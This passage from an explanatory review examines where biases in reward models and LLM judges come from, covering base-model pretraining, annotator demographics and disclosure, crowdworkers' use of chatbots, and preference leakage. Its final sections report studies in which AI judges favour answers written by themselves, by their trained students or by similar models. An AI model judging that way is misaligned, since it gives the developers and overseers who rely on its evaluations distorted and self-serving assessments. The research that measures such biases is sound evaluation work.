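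Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a person in the prompt. One version was a short biography ("I was born as a female"), another was an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question about the trait with its answer. Across 180 groups the effect sizes were tiny (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without the description. Most of the data date from late 2024, so newer reward models might respond differently.

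### A political lean from true and false statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested political views more directly. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. One topic, given as an example in MIT News' *Study*, is whether the law should require paid family leave or leave it to employers. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

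The annotators' politics could explain why reward models score left-leaning statements higher, so the researchers trained new reward models on true and false statements instead. One true statement was that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement was that the Danube is Africa's longest river. They used four such datasets, after removing the few political items they found, and three sizes of Pythia, an open language model. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

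Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that researchers shouldn't treat a left-leaning bias as a defect. On this view, an honest model accepts the scientific consensus on subjects like climate change, which puts it closer to liberal positions.

The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. Combining the overall and topic coefficients from Fulay and colleagues' regression gives the truth-trained models a left lean of 0.23 points on labour unions, 0.12 on LGBTQ+ rights and only 0.07 on climate change. It gives them a right lean of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. Scientific consensus might explain the lean on climate, but disputes about labour unions are largely about values and interests.

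Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* gives two other possible explanations. The "truthful" datasets may not be fully objective, or the base model may already associate truth with one side's politics. Fulay and colleagues tested a version of the first explanation, in which false statements and right-leaning ones share a stylistic feature, such as more negations. A simple program that counted short word sequences showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, but not when trained on the other three datasets.

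The political statements could also produce the lean, since every test used the same set. One pair sets a left-leaning claim that clean energy "will create jobs" against a right-leaning claim that subsidies "waste taxpayer money". A reward model that favours upbeat sentences would prefer the first even if it had no political leaning. The right-leaning statements may be less typical of their side, too. When the researchers had another language model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average 65% probability of being conservative. All 12 combinations also use base models from the Pythia family, so anything peculiar to Pythia would affect every result.

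Even so, the experiment weakens the case for blaming annotators for this political lean. Nobody expressed a political preference in the truth datasets, so a reward model can acquire the lean without learning it from annotators' political preferences.

### The same preferences on different base models

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. In that case, the scores depend only on how often annotators prefer each answer, so any systematic bias comes from their feedback. Real preference datasets are finite and don't cover most of the answers a reward model might have to score. The base model's existing associations can affect the scores for those answers.

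In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such associations in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with "agency", meaning individual achievement, and "communion", meaning relationships with others.

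Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations and reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean. They are differences of degree, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring replies. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

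The results for moral vocabulary are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but these differences did not reverse when the question asked about the worst thing. They may therefore reflect how readily a base model produces certain words, whatever the question.

Different developers had trained the ten models, often on different data, so the researchers built their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

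They then trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the pairs made little difference, but more pairs reduced the gap, and about 100,000 seemed necessary to overcome most of it. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma versions after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

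The two reward models in each comparison learned from the same human choices, so the annotators can't explain the gap between them. This is the strongest evidence here that base models matter, but it comes from one-word replies, which look little like the answers in preference datasets. Preference training may constrain the scores of ordinary answers more tightly, leaving the base model less influence.

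### Before or after the base model became a chatbot

The title of Christian and colleagues' paper attributes the inherited difference to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. But their own reward models started from language models that Meta and Google had already turned into chatbots through post-training, which can include training on human preferences. Some of the difference could therefore come from earlier annotators.

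The researchers checked this by comparing the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assigned to agency and communion words. The same pattern appeared in the versions without post-training, so at least part of the difference comes from pretraining.

Studies disagree about when models' other opinions arise. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the training datasets of open models all lean left. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, in most cases even before post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) likewise reports that base models' policy recommendations lean left, though generally less than chatbots' do.

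Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found the opposite for attitudes to countries. They took models from seven families, before and after post-training, gave them stories about international disputes, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards favoured it by 2.91 on a log-odds scale, or about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect given the developer's country, but that count alone could easily be chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

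Despite the paper's title, annotators may not have caused these shifts. Developers also choose the example answers, the rules and any AI-written data used in post-training. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after the whole process, so they could not separate these influences.

### The Ghost Annotator and the largest group

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small chatbots, not reward models, on four datasets of offensive or harmful posts. It reports a case where the models matched the largest annotator group less closely than any other group. One might expect the opposite if models learned their views from annotators.

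Lai and colleagues measured how poorly each human label fitted a model's predictions, and summarised each annotator by the spread of these scores. They summarised each model in the same way, as a "ghost annotator", using only the posts where the model's label matched none of the annotators' labels. They then counted how many members of each demographic group were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the ghost annotator. If background made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter.

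The comparison used annotators from the one dataset with balanced demographics. When the researchers built the ghost from any of the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa always came last, at 21% to 22%, even though they were the largest group, with 169 people. Lai and colleagues conclude that a larger share of the pool doesn't guarantee a closer match, and suggest that pretraining data under-represent this group's views.

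The shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. About 36 of the 169 men (21.5%) were in the closest quarter, compared with an expected 42. The difference is roughly one standard error, and the lowest of ten groups would usually fall at least that far below average by chance. The 12 combinations of model and dataset agree almost exactly, but they all use the same 169 men. When the researchers built the ghost from the men's own dataset, the result varied by model, and for one model 27% of the men were in the closest quarter.

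A more basic problem is that these annotators labelled the test data. The study gives no reason to think that their labels also trained the four models, or that the size of their group influenced what the models learned. Even a large, reliable mismatch would therefore be weak evidence of whether training annotators pass their opinions on to models.

### The same base model with different annotators

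Testing the annotators' influence requires keeping the base model fixed and changing the annotators, the reverse of Christian and colleagues' experiment. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), using language models trained directly on people's ratings, without a reward model. They collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and trained versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

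Models trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points on the same measure, and the difference between those trained on women's and men's ratings was 3.4 points on toxicity. Some of these differences may come from which answers each group happened to rate. Each answer had only about three raters, so many answers must have been rated by only one of the two groups being compared.

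In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues trained an older reward model further on PRISM ratings from one country at a time, for seven countries. Its average accuracy at predicting the preferences of other annotators from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. The accuracy of a newer, larger reward model barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.9%.

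A refined version of the method gave more weight to preferences that differed mildly from the original model's scores. It raised the match with national survey answers from about 83% to 92% for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but not for Australia. These gains suggest that a country's annotators pass on its opinions, but the researchers compared each model only with its own country's survey. If the Chilean model matched Mexican answers equally well, the training might just have made its scores more even, which can improve the match with any divided population.

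### Crossing base models with annotator pools

The evidence that base models influence reward models is stronger than the evidence that annotators do, because Christian and colleagues held the preference pairs constant and found the same difference in the base models. These studies don't show which influence is larger, because word ranks, toxicity scores and survey matches use different scales, and no study varied both the base model and the annotators.

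A crossed experiment would separate the effect of the annotators from that of the base model. Two annotator pools would label the same answer pairs, and researchers would use each pool's labels to train reward models from several base models. Suppose the left-leaning statement scores higher 70% of the time with a Llama-based model trained on liberals' labels and 65% with one trained on conservatives' labels. If the Gemma-based versions give 60% and 55%, changing the base model moves the result by 10 points and changing the pool moves it by 5. If changing the pool affected the result for Gemma but not for Llama, neither explanation would be sufficient alone.

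Researchers would also need to train models on random halves of a single pool, since any two sets of labels produce somewhat different models. They should repeat the experiment with more pairs, because the base model's influence seems to shrink as preference data grow. They could already run a small version with the expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref, though that would compare levels of expertise, not political views.

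Like other comparisons between groups, the crossed experiment would miss any leaning that all the reward models share. Such a leaning could arise because every base model learned from similar web text. To find its source, researchers would have to train new base models on altered pretraining text, which costs far more than relabelling a preference dataset.

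## What records show about who wrote the labels

Researchers can trace a reward model's leanings to its annotators only if they know who the annotators were. The most detailed public records are in research papers and often come from voluntary surveys. Companies disclose much less about the people who label data for their current chatbots.

### Pools that developers have described

OpenAI surveyed the contractors behind InstructGPT and reported the results in a table in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Anthropic published a similar table in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes the contributors to an open chatbot project. Two later datasets, PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) and Meta's Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic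 Monoculture*, 2025), were designed to include a variety of people.

| Dataset | People described | What the paper discloses |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; 74% under 35; 89% with a degree; 32% White |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 people; recruits came from Mechanical Turk (US only) and Upwork | 25% under 35; 64% with a degree; 82% White |
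| Anthropic, select workers | 28 people, chosen mainly for the quality of their conversations | 46% under 35; 71% with a degree; 68% White |
| OpenAssistant | 270 people who answered a survey posted on Discord | Mostly male; varied education |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from the recruitment site Prolific | 75 countries; UK and US samples of 300, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in several countries, including Brazil, France and India | Gender, ethnicity, education and politics by country; 69% of Indian annotators were male |

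Pools of labellers can differ greatly even within one company. OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a group who were more likely to be White and American. The annotators for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow all lived in the UK and spoke English as a first language, and 81% were White, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

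Balancing a pool of annotators helps only with the traits it is balanced on. Meta also offers a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, in which 54% of the Indian annotators are male. That subset was not balanced by education or politics, so it may still be unrepresentative in both.

Some papers describe a platform's workers in general rather than the people who wrote their labels. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) collected no demographics and cites 2018 averages for Mechanical Turk, where 75% of workers were in the US and 16% in India. A project's own pool can be far from these averages. Anthropic, for example, used the same platform but admitted only US workers. Klie and colleagues found that similar gaps are common in how text datasets document their annotators' training and the merging of labels.

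### How 19 replies became a fact about OpenAI

The percentages in OpenAI's survey imply that only 18 people gave a nationality. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and seven other countries had one person each. If the pool had exactly 40 people, the nationalities of 22 are unknown, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis together could have made up anywhere from 20% (8 people) to 75% (30 people) of the pool.

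Later papers made firmer claims based on these replies. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals are "50% of all crowd workers" at OpenAI. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, locates 53% of the labellers in Southeast Asia, but that figure is the share of respondents (10 of 19) who gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian". The results list no South Asian category, so some of the ten were probably Bangladeshi.

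OpenAI's hiring process may also have made labelers' nationality matter less. The company screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and comparing answers. Labels from both Filipino and American hires may therefore resemble the researchers' judgements more than those of typical people in either country.

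### Counting people or counting labels

A demographic table counts each annotator once, even though some annotators write far more of the labels used to train a reward model. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The company chose its select group from these workers and kept working with them.

Only one of the 28 select workers (3.6%) was Black. That person's share of the group's labels could have been much higher or lower, such as 10% or 0.5%. Even 10% of the labels would reflect only one person's judgement, which is a poor guide to a group's.

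Projects also reuse each other's labels. Anthropic trained its reward models first on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on its workers' choices. The demographic table does not include those sites' users. Meta later used Anthropic's published data, along with other public datasets, in the reward models for Llama 2. A complete record of who wrote Llama 2's labels would therefore include Anthropic's 20 prolific workers and an unknown number of Stack Exchange users.

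### What companies disclose about newer models

Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families released up to August 2025: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Most of the information about annotators came from the early papers. The documents for GPT-4 and later OpenAI models add nothing about how the company hired or selected annotators.

The other companies also disclosed little about their annotators. Anthropic's document for Claude 3 states that several data-work platforms engage and manage its workers, and its Claude 4 document has a similar statement. Google wrote in its first Gemini report that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not specify whether these included preference data. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but gave neither the number of annotators nor their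 demographics. The Gemma and Qwen documents mention human raters or annotators but don't describe how the companies chose them.

Chalkidis found only one set of published preference data for the six model families, about 160,000 early comparisons from Anthropic. For the rest, outsiders have neither the labels nor a description of the annotators, so they can't check whether the annotators favoured longer answers or a particular dialect.

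Companies withhold some of this information because preference data are commercially valuable and detailed profiles can expose workers' identities. Neither reason prevents a company from publishing the number of annotators, their countries and the share of labels that came from the most prolific ones.

### What disappears when a dataset merges its labels

Even a published dataset may omit the information needed to study its annotators. Each additional level of detail allows further checks:

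| What the dataset keeps | What researchers can check |
|---|---|
| One merged label per item | How often a model matches the label |
| Separate anonymous votes | Which items divided the annotators |
| Votes with annotator IDs | Whether particular people are unusually strict, and whether a model does worse with new annotators |
| Votes with IDs and profiles | Whether groups of annotators label differently |

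Suppose five people each label the same 100 comments, and every vote is three to two in favour of "toxic". In one dataset the same two people dissent every time, while in another the dissenters change from comment to comment. Both datasets have the same merged labels and anonymous vote counts. You need annotator IDs to see that the first contains a consistent minority view, while the second may contain scattered mistakes.

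Anthropic's workers recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, but the company discarded every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as equal. If ten workers made similar comparisons between a cautious answer and a bold one, six might choose the cautious answer at the weakest strength and four might strongly prefer the bold one. The published data would then contain four votes for the bold answer and none for the cautious one. If the six had chosen the next strength up, the cautious answer would lead by six to four.

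Removing weak preferences may reduce noise, since some of them are probably guesses. Dataset creators could instead keep them in a separate column and let each researcher decide whether to use them.

Privacy is a better reason to remove identities, but removing them can make demographic counts inaccurate. Google removed identifying details from its records of volunteers for *LaMDA* (2022), so its demographic table counted repeat participants more than once. PRISM avoids this by linking each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. A profile can still identify someone with a rare combination of traits, so a public release may need broad categories for age and location.

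### From the make-up of a pool to a score

A demographic record cannot show by itself that a score is biased. Estimating the effect also requires knowing how differently the groups label the same items. If a group's share of the labels rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and its average rating differs from everyone else's by $d$, the overall average changes by

$$\Delta = (p_1 - p_0)\,d.$$

About 9% of Anthropic's general workers were Black. Pei and Jurgens estimated that Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.29 points higher than White annotators'. If that gap applied here, replacing White annotators until half the labels came from Black annotators would raise the average rating by about 0.12 points (0.41 × 0.29). That estimate is uncertain, and such a shift would not necessarily change which model scores higher.

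Records show whose direct judgements are missing. Sparrow's labels, for example, contain no choices by people living in India. Their absence means that nobody tested whether the labels are right for people in India, who might have made the same choices.

Records of labellers' instructions can be more informative than records of their demographics. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer a useful but partly false answer in training and reject it in evaluation.

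Anthropic's paper reports that its workers shared an error, often preferring answers with web links that did not work. The company had told them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but it did not expect much fact-checking. Anyone can test a link without knowing who labelled the answer, so this is firmer evidence of mistaken labels than anything in the demographic table.

### Did annotators teach chatbots to "delve"?

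In a 2024 article in *The Guardian*, Alex Hern attributed chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" to workers in Africa. This popular claim about annotators goes well beyond the records. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes the article's argument that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that workers passed the habit on through the examples they provided.

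A model's frequent use of a word can be traced to its annotators' regional English only if the annotators came from places where the word is common, they wrote or preferred text containing it, and training passed the habit on to the model. The records contain little evidence for the first condition. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT labellers includes one Zimbabwean and no Nigerians, though it covers fewer than half of the labellers and predates ChatGPT.

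Ugwuanyi checked how often "delve into" appears in NOW, a large collection of online news. It was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This weakens the idea that the phrase is distinctively African. It doesn't rule out Hern's narrower claim, because Nigerian business writers could still use "delve" more than British or American ones do. The collection also runs past 2022, when the phrase's frequency nearly tripled, so AI-written text may have affected the comparison between countries.

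Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched another collection, the International Corpus of English, for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. But most varieties in that collection have only about a million words. Before ChatGPT, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in NOW, so a sample that size would contain only one or two examples. That is enough text to show a broad preference for the 21 words together, but too little to show a difference in the use of "delve into" alone.

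The evidence that the habit arises after pretraining is stronger. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), two versions of a small Llama model continued about 10,000 medical abstracts. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. Of 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more often than the base version, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts. Post-training includes both example answers and human preferences, so this comparison can't show which was responsible.

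Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the words that post-training had made common. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between two abstracts of the same study. The abstracts were similar in length, but one contained many more of these words. The researchers excluded "delve" and 20 other notorious words, which participants might have recognised as signs of AI. After the researchers removed careless participants, those remaining chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

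A standard test puts the probability of such a result by chance below 1%, but it treats each person's roughly 19 choices as independent. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for repeated choices by the same person and reported a highly significant result, but they compared 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.13).

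If the preference is real, its small size doesn't rule it out as the cause. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score advantage $\Delta r$ of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Training of the kind used for InstructGPT rewards high scores but penalises departures from the starting model, with a penalty weight $\beta$. With ideal training, the odds of writing the word-rich version instead of the plain one are multiplied by

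$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}.$$

InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, which gives a factor of $e^{4.8}$, or about 120. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, and Llama used a different method, but a preference too slight for annotators to notice could still change a model's vocabulary considerably.

The earlier experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* gave a different result. Participants in India showed no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without the overused words, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. People recruited after "delve" became notorious are poor substitutes for annotators who worked before ChatGPT's release.

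Neither experiment included a comparison group from the US or the UK, so even a clear preference would not show that the annotators' countries caused it. Young people everywhere may like these words, most of which were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators hurrying through unfamiliar text may also treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live. Both experiments tested which text people choose, but Hern's account also involves the text workers write.

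PRISM links each rating to a participant's profile, so it could help test the effect of country. A researcher could check whether people from some regions rate answers containing the overused words higher than people from other regions do, after adjusting for length and topic. Outside the UK and US samples, PRISM has at most 900 people across 73 countries, or about 12 per country. That is enough to compare broad regions, but probably not to give a reliable estimate for Nigeria.

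## Labels and reference answers written by AI models

Some annotators hand their work to a chatbot, so even a complete list of a dataset's annotators may not show who produced the labels. Developers also openly use models as labellers. In both cases, a system can score higher by resembling another model.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West made the first estimate of how often crowd workers used AI models to write their answers. They paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts from a medical journal and received 46 distinct summaries. To detect machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on ones written by ChatGPT and ones written by people for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The classifier flagged 15 to 21 of the new summaries (33% to 46%), depending on how much certainty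 they required.

The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of them. This is a weak check, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in 20. The pasted text is better evidence. Thirteen pasted summaries had less than 10% overlap with the original abstract, so the workers had not simply copied from it, and the classifier flagged ten of the thirteen.

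If a benchmark used such summaries as reference answers, a system that writes like ChatGPT would gain points. But summarising an abstract is slow for a person and easy to give to a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence about tasks where a worker only clicks on a label.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed at least one machine-written answer. That figure is not the share of answers affected, and researchers who had met the problem may have been more likely to respond. Most of the 44 spotted such answers by their suspicious writing style or very fast completion, and only five used detection software. Six kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill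 in parts of the survey itself.

### Detecting copied labels

A one-word label has no writing style to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement between annotators that a language model's own labels can't explain. The researcher first has a model label the items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within each group, an annotator's score is roughly

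$$P(\text{agree with a peer on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on two different items}).$$

Suppose a model labels 100 comments "toxic", and careful annotators consider half of them toxic. Two careful annotators agree on 80 of the 100. One annotator's label for one comment would match the other's label for a different comment half the time by chance. An annotator who copies the model marks all 100 "toxic".

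| Pair of annotators | Agree on the same comment | Agree on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful annotators | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| One careful, one copying | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two copying | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Judged by simple agreement, the two copiers would look like the most reliable pair. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness because it gives more weight to annotators who agree.

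Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. On the MultiPref preference data, their method scored a randomly chosen real annotator above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid and Skene's method. On toxicity labels, the gap was smaller (91% versus 85%).

The method works best when the researcher correctly guesses which model the cheaters used. It can't detect an annotator who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer, and it would give a low score to an honest annotator who agreed with the model on nearly everything.

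How closely a language model's labels match those of human annotators depends on the task. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and measured how much the group's agreement changed. For film ratings, agreement changed little enough to count as equivalent. For fact-checking labels, the researchers could not establish equivalence, but that doesn't prove the model differed from the human annotators.

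Machine-written preference labels can also closely resemble human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a Qwen model compared answers for helpfulness and summaries for quality. It agreed with each human about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Replacing one annotator with such a model might therefore change little, but replacing all of them is riskier because copies of one model mostly repeat the same mistakes.

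### When the judge is related to the training data

Many developers train small models on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model then judges small models, it may favour those trained on its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues measured this in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

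The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. If $W_{\text{own}}$ is a student's win rate with its own teacher and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate with the rival's teacher, the student's excess is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

The score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Gemini's student then wins 60% when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o judges. Each student averages 50% across the two judges and wins 10 points more than that with its own teacher, so each excess is 10/50 and the score is 20%.

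The actual score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Descendant trained on the judge's answers, writing for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Descendant trained on the judge's answers, writing for new prompts | 22.3% |
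| Same family, closely related version (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias was therefore almost as large after an extra generation of training. The 2.8% is harder to interpret, because older judges may give more random verdicts, which would also push the score towards zero. The comparison includes no judges from unrelated families, so it doesn't show how large a score ordinary differences between judges would produce.

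A difference in quality can't easily explain the high scores, because a better student should win more often with both judges. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. Without ties, both students' excesses come from the same gap between the two judges' verdicts, and bias in Gemini alone could account for the whole gap. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with larger Qwen students.

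A separate test had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers, one of them from a model trained on GPT-4's output, and counted its choice as wrong when people had preferred the other answer. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other one. This shows a bias relative to human raters, whose own preferences may be mistaken.

Style seems to explain part of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. Some of this drop may come from having one model rewrite all the answers, which makes them more alike.

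A model passes on much more of its style when it writes the answers a student imitates than when it chooses between answers. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers, as annotators do for a preference dataset, the score was 5.2%.

### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour a model that it had no part in training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict. For two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with $n$ options, the expected agreement is

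$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1},$$

where the second term is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. Similarity is then

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions should agree 65.3% of the time (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their top choices.

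Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

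Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this could be because accurate judges tend to resemble accurate models, which give better answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy as a proxy for the accuracy of free-form answers.

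A judge that shares the misconception behind a wrong answer will mark that answer correct, so this result can occur even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Using a judge from a different company helps only if that company's model lacks the misconception.

### Do current judges favour their own answers?

A model that writes the best answers should often rank its own first, so the simplest test of self-preference, counting how often a judge does this, doesn't separate bias from quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge one another, with no judge scoring its own output. They found the same problem in a common measure that compares how much a judge supports its own family with how much it supports the others. The measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, so it made the strongest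 family, Qwen, look heavily biased and the weakest, Yi, look unbiased.

Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support each model family received from its own judge with the support from the other judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for which answer two human annotators preferred did not reduce the effect. Controlling for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced it by 61%, which suggests that familiarity matters, as it also seems to when reward models score text in familiar model styles.

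*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with newer models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it.

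The figure of 1.22 places slightly overstates the bias relative to a neutral judge, because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the remaining seven answers down. If those seven move down equally, the average bias is about 1.07 places (1.22 × 7/8).

All eight judges favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts. The figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97 places, but the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have been larger. Showing the judges the name of each answer's author reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so they evidently didn't need the names to favour their own answers.

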